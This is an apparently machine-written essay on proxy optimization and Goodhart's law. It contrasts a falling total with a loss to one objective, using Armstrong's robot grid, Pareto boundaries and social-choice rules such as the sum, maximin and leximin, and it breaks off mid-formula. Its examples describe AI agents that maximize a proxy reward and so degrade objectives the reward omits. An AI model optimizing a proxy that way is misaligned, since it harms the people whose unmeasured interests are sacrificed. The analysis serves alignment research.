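# When optimizing a proxy harms the worst-served objective rather than the total

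## Proxies, multiple objectives and the default outcome

A proxy is a measurable stand-in for something that people want but cannot easily measure or write down. Schools use test scores as a proxy for education, governments use GDP as a proxy for welfare, and designers of AI systems use scoring rules as a proxy for what users value. An agent, which may be a person, an institution or a program, optimizes a proxy by looking for whatever makes it as high as possible. This can cause harm because most things that people want have several parts, and a proxy usually depends on only some of them. The total may get worse, or one part may end up worse off than if nobody had optimized anything, even though the total improves.

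Goodhart's law is the observation that proxies break down under pressure. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control, and the law is now often stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ..." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms. Selecting for a high proxy also selects for the error in the proxy (regressional). Extreme values of the proxy may occur only in conditions where its old relation to the goal no longer holds (extremal). Intervening on the proxy may break its causal link to the goal, as when a teacher changes the grades (causal). Other agents with their own aims may exploit the measure (adversarial). These mechanisms explain why a proxy and a goal diverge, but not what kind of loss follows, because Manheim and Garrabrant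 assign the goal a single number in each state of the world.

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth describes a department that uses its publication count as a proxy for research success. At first, the two rise together. But the researchers have limited time, so they start to sacrifice qualities the count doesn't measure, such as significance and originality, until they are sending journals many variations of one paper. The department has reasons for using such a crude measure. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* points out that whether a study will replicate is often unknown in the short term, so hiring decisions based on publication records can't take it into account.

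It is harder to establish how far this has happened in real universities. Fire and Guestrin (2018), in *Over-Optimization of Academic Publishing Metrics*, analyzed more than 120 million papers, found that papers had on average become shorter and author lists longer, and interpreted this as an example of Goodhart's law. *More Papers, Not More Output* (2026) is more cautious. It argues that growing collaboration can explain the longer publication lists of early-career researchers, so a long list is not by itself evidence of gaming, though gaming may also have increased. *Shifting norms in scholarly publications* (2025), which analyzed 17 million papers published since 2000, is the most relevant here. It found that as the volume of publication rose, readability fell and claims of significance became more hyperbolic. These are measured declines in qualities that readers want from a paper, but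 the total value of research could still have risen because there is so much more of it.

### Outcomes as lists of scores

Telling the two harms apart requires more than one number per outcome. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a reservoir with a hydroelectric plant, whose operators want more power, fewer irrigation shortages and less risk of flooding. Engineers commonly combine such aims into one number by assigning a reward or penalty to each event, watching what the agent does, and adjusting the values. Hayes and colleagues object that this number gives little insight into a bad result. If a robot smashes a vase, for example, the number might show only that swerving would have scored 3.451 points lower, and not that it would have saved the vase but made a collision with the dog slightly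 more likely.

So let an outcome be a list of scores, s = (s₁, …, sₙ), with one score for each objective and higher scores better. The default is a second list, d = (d₁, …, dₙ), against which gains and losses count. It might hold the scores at the start, or the scores that would result if the agent did nothing. Four quantities come from these two lists:

- The gain of objective i is sᵢ − dᵢ. A negative gain is a loss.
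- The total is the sum of all the scores, s₁ + … + sₙ, or a weighted sum if some objectives matter more than others. The total of the gains is the total of the outcome minus the total of the default.
- The worst level is the lowest score in the outcome, min sᵢ.
- The worst gain is the smallest of the gains, min (sᵢ − dᵢ). When it is below zero, at least one objective has lost.

Suppose a department's research is scored for amount, reach and originality on a common scale, and the default outcome is (4, 4, 4). The agent's proxy is the sum of the scores for amount and reach. Originality is an omitted objective, meaning that it matters but the proxy does not depend on it. If the agent brings about (9, 9, 1), the proxy rises from 8 to 18 and the total from 12 to 19. Amount and reach each gain 5, but originality, the worst-served objective, ends 3 below its default. The agent has done well as judged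 by the total, but anyone who cares mainly about originality would rather it had done nothing.

With (5, 5, 1) instead, the proxy still rises, from 8 to 10, and originality loses as much as before. But amount and reach gain only one point each, too little to make up for that loss, so the total falls from 12 to 11. The table shows both outcomes beside the default and a milder change.

| Outcome | Gains | Total | Worst level | Worst gain |
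|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 4, 4), the default | 0, 0, 0 | 12 | 4 | 0 |
| (6, 5, 4) | 2, 1, 0 | 15 | 4 | 0 |
| (9, 9, 1) | 5, 5, −3 | 19 | 1 | −3 |
| (5, 5, 1) | 1, 1, −3 | 11 | 1 | −3 |

The worst level and the worst gain rise and fall together in this table only because every objective has the same default. The totals are meaningful only if a point of originality is worth as much as a point of reach, or if the points are weighted to make them comparable.

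The move from (4, 4, 4) to (6, 5, 4) is a Pareto improvement, a change that raises at least one objective and lowers none. The Pareto boundary is the set of outcomes in which no objective can rise unless another falls. *Post Hoc Extraction of Pareto Fronts for Continuous Control* (2026) uses the common alternative name, Pareto front. Reaching the boundary can still harm an objective. If resources are tight enough, (9, 9, 1) is on the boundary, because restoring originality would require reducing amount or reach.

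The idea of a Pareto improvement also doesn't settle whether the agent should have moved from (4, 4, 4) to (9, 9, 1), because neither that move nor its reverse is a Pareto improvement. Hayes and colleagues explain that lists of scores have only a partial order, so choosing the best course of action requires more information about how to weigh or rank the objectives. Possible rules include maximizing the total, maximin, which picks the outcome with the highest worst level, and requiring that the worst gain stay at or above zero.

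In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn from numerical feedback, a reward function assigns a number to what happens, and the agent tries to make the total as large as possible. A reward function that only approximates what the designer wants is a proxy. A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its action in each situation, and it can involve chance.

### What the default does

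How much each objective gains or loses depends on the default it is compared with, and people can reasonably disagree about which default is right. Suppose originality in the example was already declining and would have reached 0 without the agent, while amount and reach would have stayed at 4. The outcome (9, 9, 1) then leaves originality 3 points below where it started but 1 point above where it would have been without the agent, so no objective loses if the second default is used.

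Attempts to define harm in general face the same difficulty. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) proposes, roughly, that an event harms someone when it causes the utility of the outcome (a number for how good it is for that person) to be lower than a default utility. In one of its cases, an autonomous car comes upon a stationary car with too little time to hand over control, so it steers into the safety fence and injures its driver, Bob. Bob is better off than if the car had done nothing, because the collision would have injured both drivers far more severely. But he believes that with a warning he could have swerved around the obstacle unhurt, and he is worse off relative to that default. Beckers and colleagues let the default vary between cases and regard the resulting room for disagreement as a strength of the definition, since people who disagree about whether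 a doctor harms a patient in great pain by euthanasia may be disagreeing about the right default.

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, likewise make the default action part of any question about harm, and stress that it need not be "do nothing". In a medical comparison, the default may be another treatment. Work on proxies usually considers a narrower range of defaults. Stuart Armstrong (2019), in *When Goodharting is optimal*, uses a default in which nobody tries to raise or lower any of the reward functions under consideration. Neth uses the status quo as the baseline.

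### A falling total or a loss somewhere

Formal work on proxies mostly judges the result by one overall number. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) models a content recommender with four attributes: ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. A resource limit forces trade-offs among them, but the model defines overall utility as their sum. When the recommender optimizes only revenue and engagement quality, this sum rises for a while, levels off and then drops quickly, and the paper treats the drop as the failure.

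Later models follow the same pattern with different thresholds. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, call a result catastrophic when the expected value of what the agent does falls below a safety threshold. They set this threshold no higher than "contemporary value", which they think of as the designer's position before any AI is in use. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, call a proxy catastrophic to a given degree if ever stronger optimization is certain to bring expected human value down to a given level or lower. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) distinguishes a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimization becomes useless, from a strong form in which it lowers the expected value of the true goal.

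The overall number in such models need not be a simple sum. Neth, for example, allows the true utility function to include concerns about fairness and justice. Even so, a loss to one objective counts only to the extent that it lowers the overall number.

Neth uses a small model that shows how much this matters. It has two features, happiness x and beauty y, and true value is x + y. Limited resources mean that 2ˣ + 2ʸ can be at most 20, and neither feature can go below 0. The proxy is happiness alone, and an agent that maximizes it ends at about (4.25, 0) wherever it begins. From (3, 3), the total falls from 6 to about 4.25. From (2, 2), the total rises from 4 to about 4.25, so Neth counts the result as better than the starting point, even though beauty falls from 2 to its minimum of 0.

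The two harms can also occur one after the other. A commenter on the post *All I know is Goodhart* imagines someone whose true utility is x + 2y but who optimizes only x, because y has always been 10 and nobody has noticed that it matters. At the start, x is 2 and the weighted total is 22. Raising x to 10 leaves y unchanged and brings the total to 30, which is a Pareto improvement. After that, x and y compete for the same resources, with x + y ≤ 20, so each further unit of x reduces y by one. At x = 20, y is 0 and the total is 20, lower than at the start. The commenter's point is this final drop, but y is harmed well before it. At x = 14, for example, y has fallen to 6 while the total is 26, still above its default of 22. The total does not fall below that default until x passes 18.

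In a 2019 post, Armstrong argued that optimizing a proxy does more damage when the candidate reward functions conflict, and at first described the conflict as "negative sum". An anonymous commenter objected that in Armstrong's own robot example the damaging case had the larger sum, and suggested that "negative min" relative to the default was closer to the real problem. Armstrong agreed that the wording was wrong and corrected it.

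The question is whether a falling total or a negative worst gain, meaning that at least one objective ends up below its default, better describes the harm of optimizing a proxy. As the commenter noted, a negative worst gain is the weaker condition, because the total cannot fall below its default unless some objective loses, but an objective can lose while the total rises. It therefore catches losses that the total misses, including very small ones. With a default of (4, 4, 4), it flags both (9, 9, 1) and (100, 100, 3.9), although the total rises in each case, and few people would call the second a harm worth preventing.

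## A robot example in which the total rises and one objective loses

The exchange over "negative sum" and "negative min" was about a robot on a small grid. In the post, dated 19 December 2019, Armstrong starts with a row of three squares. Each turn, the robot can move one square left or right, or stay where it is. It earns 1 for every turn in the left square under one reward function, UL, and 1 for every turn in the right square under another, UR. The robot doesn't know which of the two is correct and has no way to find out, but it gives UL a probability of 50.1% and UR a probability of 49.9%. Armstrong treats UL and UR as rival candidates for one correct reward function. The arithmetic is the same if they are two objectives that both matter, with weights of 0.501 and 0.499.

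### Why the robot goes left and stays there

A turn in the left square has an expected reward of 0.501 × 1 + 0.499 × 0 = 0.501. A turn in the right square has an expected reward of 0.499, and a turn in the middle has 0. So the best policy is to go left and stay there forever. UR then scores zero on every turn because of a gap of 0.2 percentage points, which Armstrong admits "feels wrong".

The robot loses reward by splitting its time between the two ends, because it gets none while it crosses the middle. If it shuttles back and forth without pausing, it reaches each end once every four turns, so UL and UR each average 0.25 per turn. Longer stays reduce this loss, and with n turns at each end, each reward function averages n/(2n + 2), which approaches 0.5 but never reaches it.

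Suppose an advocate for UR wants only a high score under UR and must choose the robot's rule before the probabilities are known. UR has an even chance of being the more probable function. If the robot maximizes the more probable function, it scores 1 per turn under UR in half of the cases and 0 in the other half, an average of 0.5. Shuttling always scores less than 0.5. The advocate therefore accepts the rule in advance (ex ante) and objects only after learning that UR is less probable (ex post). An advocate for UL would reason the same way. Maximizing the less probable function, or one picked at random, would give the same average in advance.

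This agreement depends on the chances being equal, and Armstrong expects them to be unequal in the cases people worry about. What people really want is complicated, so a learning process that favors simple reward functions will tend to give it a low probability. If UR had a one in ten chance of coming out ahead, its advocate could expect 0.1 per turn from the robot's rule, compared with 0.25 from even the crudest shuttling. A similar problem arises when the correct reward function is hard to increase, because the robot will put its effort into easier ones. Armstrong's remedy for that second problem is to rescale the functions before combining them.

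The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah pointed out another limit in the comments. The example assumes that the robot can't learn more about the correct reward function. Shah said that if it could, learning more would almost always be better than settling on the most likely function or on the average, and Armstrong agreed.

In the plain example, both scores are 0 under Armstrong's no-effort default. Going left produces gains of 1 and 0, so it is a Pareto improvement and neither objective loses yet. UR's advocate misses a possible gain but is no worse off than if the robot had done nothing.

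### A shared square and an antagonistic square

Armstrong then adds squares that count under both reward functions. In the first variant, a turn in one new square scores 0.7 under UL and 0.5 under UR, and a turn in a second scores 0.5 under UL and 0.7 under UR. The robot's expected reward in the first square is 0.501 × 0.7 + 0.499 × 0.5 = 0.6002, which is higher than the 0.501 in the plain left square, so it goes there and stays. UR now gets 0.5 per turn even though the robot still assigns UL the higher probability. A robot that maximized only the more probable function would stay in the plain left square, and UR would get 0. Armstrong considers that a mistake, and assumes from then on that the robot weights all the reward functions by their probabilities.

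In the second variant, one new square scores 1.5 under UL and −0.1 under UR, again with a mirror-image square. The expected reward for the first square is 0.501 × 1.5 − 0.499 × 0.1 = 0.7016. The robot goes to this square and stays, which lowers UR by 0.1 on every turn.

| Square where the robot stays | Gain under UL | Gain under UR | Robot's expected reward | Total gain | Worst gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
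| Plain left | 1 | 0 | 0.501 | 1 | 0 |
| Shared | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.6002 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| Antagonistic | 1.5 | −0.1 | 0.7016 | 1.4 | −0.1 |

Armstrong presented the shared square as a case in which optimizing an uncertain reward does little damage, and the antagonistic square as the case in which "negative interactions" make everything worse. Ranking the squares by their worst gain gives the same order, but ranking them by total reverses it.

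With an even chance of being the favored function, UR can expect half of the total gain, which is 0.5 per turn in the plain example, 0.6 with the shared squares and 0.7 with the antagonistic ones. So UR's advocate would accept the antagonistic grid in advance, as Armstrong notes, and would even prefer it to the other two. The loss of 0.1 matters only to someone who judges each objective separately after the robot has chosen.

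### From "negative sum" to "negative min"

The commenter first suspected that limited resources would make the interaction between reward functions negative-sum. Armstrong replied that spending a resource is generally zero-sum, and the commenter conceded that a single agent has no rivals for it. The commenter then raised the objection about the totals and suggested that the problem was instead that the best squares for one reward function were bad for the other.

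Armstrong answered that words like "negative-sum" have no meaning without a default, because adding a large enough fixed bonus to every player's payoff turns a negative-sum game into a positive-sum one. He also tried a definition based on effort, in which the robot has a fixed budget for raising the two rewards. The interaction is zero-sum if the robot can raise either reward roughly independently of the other, weakly negative if raising one makes the other harder to raise, and strongly negative if raising one lowers the other. Armstrong later marked this comment as no longer endorsed.

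Changing the default couldn't fix the original wording. If the default shifts each score by some amount x, the total is 0.5 + 0.7 + 2x at the shared square and 1.5 − 0.1 + 2x at the antagonistic one. The second total is larger by 0.2 whatever x is, and Armstrong dropped the wording.

To prove that "negative min" is the weaker condition, let g₁, …, gₙ be the gains of n objectives, G their total and m the smallest gain. No gain is below m, so G ≥ nm, and therefore m ≤ G/n. If G is negative, m must be negative too. The inequality also gives the least that the worst-served objective can have lost. For example, if two objectives together end 1 below their default, at least one of them has lost 0.5 or more. The same argument works for a weighted total with positive weights, with G/n replaced by the weighted average of the gains.

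The converse is false, since the antagonistic square has G = 1.4 and m = −0.1. A positive total also doesn't limit how negative m can be, since gains of 101.4 and −100 would add up to 1.4 too.

The commenter's criterion identifies the case that Armstrong considered worse, but it misses the problem in the first example. The robot's indifference to UR there looked like Goodhart's law, but the plain left square has a worst gain of exactly zero, so "negative min" doesn't flag it. Armstrong used the shape of the Pareto boundary to explain that indifference.

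### Rounded and flat Pareto boundaries

We can plot each policy as a point whose coordinates are its average scores per turn under UL and UR. In the plain example, the robot can reach (1, 0) by staying left and (0, 1) by staying right. It can get arbitrarily close to any point on the straight line between these two points by making long stays at both ends. Every point on that line has a total of 1, so all are equally good under equal weights. With weights of 0.501 and 0.499, the best point is (1, 0), and swapping the weights moves it to (0, 1).

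*Trade-off Invariance for Weighted Scalarizations in Multi-Objective Optimization* (Klemenc and Scagliotti, 2026) works through the same case with costs instead of rewards. On a straight boundary, optimizing a weighted sum selects one end or the other unless the weights are exactly equal, in which case every point ties.

Suppose instead that the best available outcomes formed a rounded boundary, the quarter circle x² + y² = 1, where x is the score under UL and y the score under UR. Weights of 0.501 and 0.499 would select about (0.709, 0.706), and swapping the weights would only swap those two scores. Armstrong says that such small errors have small effects when the boundary is "nice and rounded", but are likely to push the outcome to one end when it is flat. He expects flat boundaries more often when the reward functions are antagonistic than when they only compete for resources. His example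 of antagonism is keeping people happy versus negative utilitarianism, the view that what matters is reducing suffering.

The commenter extended this account to boundaries that curve inward, where extreme policies are optimal even with moderate beliefs. Frommann (2026), in *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization*, tested inward-curving and rounded boundaries using 99 weightings of two criteria to be minimized. On the inward-curving boundary, the weighted sum selected only the endpoints. The even compromise there has a value of about 0.562 on each criterion, while an endpoint has values of 0 and 1, which average 0.5. On the rounded boundary, the even compromise has a value of about 0.373 on each criterion, so its average is lower than that of the endpoints.

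If a robot can divide its time between policies, the boundary of what it can achieve never curves inward, because splitting its turns between two policies can produce any result on the straight line between them. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that in Markov decision processes, the standard model of an agent that acts step by step, the boundary consists of flat pieces that meet at corners when long-run averages are what count. *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (2024) shows, for a closely related model, that policies with no element of chance, such as "go left and stay", can reach the corners. A weighted total always has a best point at a corner, which is why Armstrong's robot settles in one square in all three versions.

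The effect on UR therefore depends on where the corners are. The shared squares add corners at (0.7, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.7), between (1, 0) and (0, 1), which makes the boundary roughly round. The robot now chooses the plain left square over the shared ones only if its probability for UL exceeds 62.5%, compared with 50% in the plain example. This fits the commenter's summary that on a rounded boundary "extreme policies require strong beliefs."

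Even on a smooth boundary, the same small error in the weights can shift the outcome a long way in one place and hardly at all in another. *SURF* (Jiang, Huang and Chen, 2026) studies problems with strongly convex costs, whose curvature makes the chosen point move continuously as the weights change, though its speed varies along the boundary.

A round boundary does not by itself prevent a loss either. Its shape determines how far the outcome moves toward one end, but whether that counts as a loss depends on the default. On the quarter circle, a 90% belief in UL leaves UR with about 0.11, which is a gain if the default is 0. If the default were 0.6 for each function, UR would lose once the robot's belief in UL passed about 57%.

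The antagonistic grid has a flat boundary like the plain one, but at each of its ends, (1.5, −0.1) and (−0.1, 1.5), one function is below the default. The robot could still avoid harming UR by spending one turn in sixteen at the mirror-image square. If its stays were long enough to make travel negligible, UR would average exactly 0 and UL would average 1.4, and the robot's expected reward would fall only from 0.7016 to 0.7014. An even split would bring each function close to 0.7 per turn, compared with 0.7 and 0.5 at the shared square. So a higher total doesn't require UR's loss in Armstrong's example, which raises the robot's expected reward by only 0.0002 per turn.

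### Diminishing returns

Armstrong thinks much of the fear of Goodhart's law comes from knowing that values have diminishing returns while the examples leave them out. Twice as much friendship with no fun isn't as good as a world with both. He changes the plain example so that a robot that has already spent n turns in a square earns 1/(log n + 1) for the next one. This reward falls very slowly, and after a thousand turns the robot still earns about 0.13 per turn. He also discounts later rewards, which is equivalent to giving the experiment a fixed chance of ending each turn. The best policy then visits both squares infinitely often, provided each reward function has a nonzero probability, however small.

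This happens because the reward in a familiar square keeps falling toward zero, while the unvisited square keeps its full value. With probabilities of 50.1% and 49.9%, the unvisited square becomes the better choice almost at once. But a guarantee that holds "infinitely often" can do very little for the less probable function. Suppose the robot gives UL a probability of 90%, and the first turn in either square earns 1. The next turn on the left is worth less than a first turn on the right only after about 3,000 turns. If the experiment has a 1% chance of ending each turn, the chance that it lasts that long is less than one in a trillion. UR now matters in principle, but its expected score is practically zero.

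Stronger diminishing returns help more. Klemenc and Scagliotti also consider a rule that squares each objective's shortfall from its best possible value, then weights and adds the squares, so large shortfalls count disproportionately. In the plain example, this rule selects the point (0.501, 0.499), which gives UR almost half of what is available.

When the two functions are fully opposed, with ends at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), no such adjustment can make both gain, because whatever one gains the other loses. At most, diminishing returns could keep the robot close to the default. Armstrong similarly wrote, in the comment he later withdrew, that diminishing returns reduce weak conflicts but can't solve strong ones.

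In *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*, a 2021 follow-up, Armstrong argues that the robot should not simply maximize the minimum, even if the worst gain shows where the harm lies. He distinguishes things that are valuable in proportion to their amount, things that are necessary, such as the existence of conscious minds, and things that are disastrous below some level. An agent unsure which variables belong in which group could average over the possibilities or maximize the minimum across them. Armstrong prefers the average because it takes account of known trade-offs. If one supposedly necessary variable is already below zero, an agent that maximizes the minimum would give up almost any amount of ordinary value for a tiny chance of raising it. The average can also include a penalty for a particular loss if there is good reason to fear it.

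A commenter on that post replied with the example of an opponent who has placed landmines where they will do the most damage. A driver who can't predict the positions has to plan for the worst arrangement. Planning for the minimum makes sense there because the opponent is trying to bring it about, whereas in the robot's grid UR loses only because it came second by 0.2 percentage points.

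## Totals, worst levels and worst gains compared

The commenter's "negative min" and the rule of maximizing the minimum, which Armstrong rejected in 2021, both depend on the worst-served objective, so they are easy to confuse. But "negative min" compares each objective with its own default, while maximizing the minimum compares the objectives with one another.

Any criterion of this sort requires choosing how to combine the scores, by adding them up or taking the lowest, and what to compare them with, which could be nothing, the best possible result, or the default. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, treat these two choices as separate when they compare ways of settling conflicts between groups. They note that the sum and the minimum can each be applied to absolute or relative gains.

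Let T* be the highest total of any available outcome, and let bᵢ be the highest score that any available outcome gives objective i. The two choices then produce six criteria:

| Compared with | Adding up | Taking the worst |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Total: Σ sᵢ | Worst level: min sᵢ |
| The best possible | Regret: T* − Σ sᵢ | Largest shortfall: max (bᵢ − sᵢ) |
| The default | Total gain: Σ (sᵢ − dᵢ) | Worst gain: min (sᵢ − dᵢ) |

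Regret and shortfalls should be small, and the other four quantities should be large.

When we add the scores up, it hardly matters what we compare them with. T* and the default's total are fixed numbers, so total, regret and total gain all rank the outcomes in the same order. Comparing with the default only adds a zero line, which shows whether the total has fallen. The comparison matters a great deal for the worst score, because subtracting a different number from each objective's score can change which objective is worst.

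Suppose an agent changes the scores on four objectives from the default, (1, 6, 6, 5), to (3, 4, 6, 5). The total stays at 18, so the change is neutral by that measure. The worst level rises from 1 to 3, which is an improvement by maximin. The gains over the default are 2, −2, 0 and 0, so the worst gain is −2 and the second objective is harmed. If these are the only two outcomes available, the best possible scores are (3, 6, 6, 5). The largest shortfall from those scores is 2 in both outcomes, so the change is also neutral by largest shortfall.

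Moving from (3, 4, 6, 5) to (1, 6, 6, 5) would also give a worst gain of −2, so judging by worst gain favors staying at whichever outcome is the default. Maximin prefers (3, 4, 6, 5) wherever the agent starts.

### Harsanyi, Rawls and leximin

The arguments for each way of combining scores come largely from debates about how to judge a society, with people in the place of objectives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice* sets out two arguments for the sum by the economist John Harsanyi. In 1953 he imagined an impartial observer who has an equal chance of becoming anyone in the population. The observer's expected utility is then the average of everyone's utilities, and for a fixed population the average and the sum rank outcomes the same way. In 1955 he proved that if a planner maximizes expected social welfare and respects individuals' preferences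 between risky prospects, social welfare must be a weighted sum of individual utilities.

Maximin comes from the philosopher John Rawls's difference principle, published in 1971, which judges a society by the position of its worst-off members. Rawls applied it to "primary goods", such as income and opportunities, rather than to welfare. He and Harsanyi both asked what people would choose without knowing who they would be, but they disagreed partly about how cautious such people should be. A very risk-averse observer in Harsanyi's argument could come arbitrarily close to maximin.

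Harsanyi's 1955 theorem is easier to apply to objectives than his observer, who would have to imagine being a flood risk or an irrigation supply. Suppose an agent can score 0.4 on each of two objectives for certain, or toss a coin between scores of (1, 0) and (0, 1). The toss raises the expected score on each objective to 0.5, so a planner who respects what is better for each objective in expectation must take it. An agent that maximizes the expected minimum refuses the toss, because one of the two objectives always ends at 0.

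The agent could instead take the minimum of the expected scores, which is 0.5 for the toss. *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Foale and colleagues, 2024) recommends averaging first when the average over many episodes matters, and averaging last when each episode matters by itself. The order changes the result for a minimum but not for a sum. Averaging first satisfies one of Harsanyi's conditions but breaks the other, because the agent no longer maximizes an expected value. Some people would accept breaking it. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that Harsanyi's view requires a planner who is indifferent between (1, 0) and (0, 1) to consider a coin toss between them no better, although the toss gives both people the same prospects.

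Maximin can't rank outcomes that have the same worst level, and all outcomes do if one objective stays at 0 whatever the agent does. Leximin, short for lexical maximin, breaks the tie by comparing the second-worst level, then the third-worst, and so on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of (1, 2, 5), (1, 3, 5) and (1, 3, 6), which maximin treats as equally good and leximin ranks in increasing order. Rawls endorsed leximin.

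Breaking ties doesn't make the rule any less extreme. Leximin would approve a change from (1, 6, 6, 5) to (1.1, 2, 2, 2), which raises the worst level by 0.1 but reduces the total from 18 to 7.1. d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, describe leximin as a dictatorship of a rank instead of a person, because the lowest rank at which two outcomes differ decides between them.

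### Units and zero points

Sen (2011), in *Information and invariance in normative choice*, proposes that we assess a principle of choice by the information it requires and excludes. We can find out what information a criterion requires by changing how we measure the scores and checking whether its result changes.

Suppose two objectives have gains of +2 and −1, and the second is a distance in yards. The total gain is +1. If we measure the same distance in feet, the second gain becomes −3 and the total becomes −1. The worst gain goes from −1 to −3, but it stays negative because changing units can't turn a loss into a gain.

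The next table applies several changes of scale to the move from (1, 6, 6, 5) to (3, 4, 6, 5).

| How the scores change | Total | Worst level | Worst gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 18 → 18 | 1 → 3 | −2 |
| Triple the second objective | 30 → 26 | 1 → 3 | −6 |
| Add 10 to the first objective | 28 → 28 | 5 → 4 | −2 |
| Square every score | 98 → 86 | 1 → 9 | −20 |

Adding 10 to the first objective's score in both outcomes reverses the maximin ranking, because that objective no longer has the lowest score. The ranking by total doesn't change, since both totals rise by 10. Squaring every score preserves the order of the scores, so the move is still better under maximin, but it now lowers the total. The worst gain is negative in every row.

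Amartya Sen extended social choice theory in 1970 to handle such differences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* distinguishes three kinds of comparison that a rule might rely on. Level comparisons are about whether one person's welfare is at least as high as another's, unit comparisons are about how large one person's gain or loss is relative to another's, and zero comparisons are about whether someone's welfare is above, at or below a fixed zero. Maximin relies on level comparisons between people, and the sum relies on unit comparisons. A "head-count rule", which prefers the outcome with fewer people below zero, relies only on zero comparisons.

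If we set each objective's zero at its default level, we can find the sign of the worst gain by comparing each objective only with its own zero. We need to know whether power output and flood risk each went up or down, but we don't need to compare power with flood risk.

Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that if we know only how each person ranks the outcomes, no rule can turn every possible set of rankings into an overall ranking while meeting three modest conditions. If everyone prefers one outcome to another, the overall ranking must place it higher. The ranking of two outcomes must depend only on how people rank those two, which is the independence condition. And no single person may dictate the result. Sen showed that the impossibility remains even if each person's welfare has a meaningful numerical scale, as long as the scales can't be compared between people. Roberts (2006) explains why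 in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*. Comparing the sizes of one person's gains takes at least three outcomes, and independence lets a rule use only two at a time.

The no-loss test only divides outcomes into those in which some objective is below its default and those in which none is. It avoids Arrow's result because it doesn't rank all the outcomes. A head-count rule ranks them by how many objectives have lost, but it treats a loss of 0.1 the same as a loss of 100. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes such rules as less compelling than maximin or the sum.

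Ranking outcomes by the size of their worst gain also requires common units. Suppose one outcome has gains of (−2, 0) and another has gains of (0, −1). The second ranks higher because its worst gain is −1 rather than −2. If we triple the second objective's numbers, the gains become (−2, 0) and (0, −3), and the first outcome ranks higher. The result of the sign test is still a loss in both outcomes.

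D'Aspremont and Gevers proved that when units are comparable between people but levels are not, the sum is the only rule that meets three conditions: independence, anonymity (it makes no difference who has which welfare level) and the strong Pareto principle (the rule approves every Pareto improvement). Ranking by worst gain also uses units without levels, but this is consistent with their result because it breaks independence. Its ranking of two outcomes also depends on a third, the default. With a default of (0, 0, 0, 0), the worst gains of (1, 6, 6, 5) and (3, 4, 6, 5) are 1 and 3, so the second outcome is better. With (1, 6, 6, 5) as the default, they are 0 and −2, so the first is better.

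When levels are comparable but units are not, d'Aspremont and Gevers derive leximin by adding two conditions. People who are indifferent between all the outcomes must not affect the ranking, and the rule must not be leximin's mirror image, which favors the best-off. The sum also meets both conditions, so the rules differ only in the comparisons they use. In *Essays in Welfare Economics*, Raschka (2024) reaches a similar result with only two conditions, the strong Pareto principle and a general principle for settling conflicts between two people. These lead to majority rule, leximin or the sum, depending on which comparisons are possible.

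We can often say that one person is worse off than another, but level comparisons between objectives are harder to interpret. It isn't clear what it would mean for a reservoir's power output to be "lower" than its safety from flooding unless someone first puts both on a common scale. Unit comparisons seem easier, since engineers can ask how much power they would give up to avoid a given shortage of irrigation water. The difficulty of comparing levels is a reason to be wary of applying maximin to raw scores, even though it looks like the cautious choice.

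Roberts points out that adding the same amount to everyone's welfare, or multiplying everyone's by the same factor, doesn't change how their levels or units compare. Suppose a rule that uses only these comparisons treats (10, 10) and (8, 14] as equally good. If we halve all the scores and add 5, these become (10, 10) and (9, 12). If we double them and subtract 10, they become (10, 10) and (6, 18). The rule must treat all four outcomes as equally good, so it can't become more averse to inequality as inequality grows. A meaningful zero, which a default can provide, removes this restriction.

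### The worst gain as a total under the worst weights

The total and the worst gain are more closely related than their different verdicts suggest. Let g₁, …, gₙ be the gains, and let w₁, …, wₙ be weights that are at least zero and sum to one. The weighted total of the gains is w₁g₁ + … + wₙgₙ. As in the proof about "negative min", this average can't be lower than the smallest gain. It equals the smallest gain when all the weight is on that objective. Therefore:

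min over all weights of Σ wᵢgᵢ = min gᵢ

So no objective loses exactly when no weighting makes the total fall. This holds even if every weight must be positive, because if an objective has lost, putting nearly all the weight on it and a little on each of the others still makes the total fall.

This is also why changing an objective's units doesn't change the sign of the worst gain. Tripling an objective's numbers affects a total the same way as tripling its weight, and the test already covers every weight.

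The no-loss test is extremely demanding because it lets someone who cares about only one objective veto a change. We can calculate how extreme the weights must be before the total falls. In the university department example, the change from (4, 4, 4) to (9, 9, 1) had gains of 5, 5 and −3. If originality has weight w, the weighted total is 5(1 − w) − 3w, which is negative when w is above 62.5%. The change to (100, 100, 3.9) had gains of 96, 96 and −0.1, so originality would need a weight above about 99.9%. In Armstrong's antagonistic square, the threshold for UR is 93.75%. All three changes fail the no-loss test, but only the first has a threshold low enough that many people might hold such weights.

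A possible compromise is to give every objective a weight of at least ε. In the worst case for the agent, each objective gets ε and the one with the smallest gain gets everything left over. The lowest possible weighted total is then

(1 − nε) · min gᵢ + ε · Σ gᵢ

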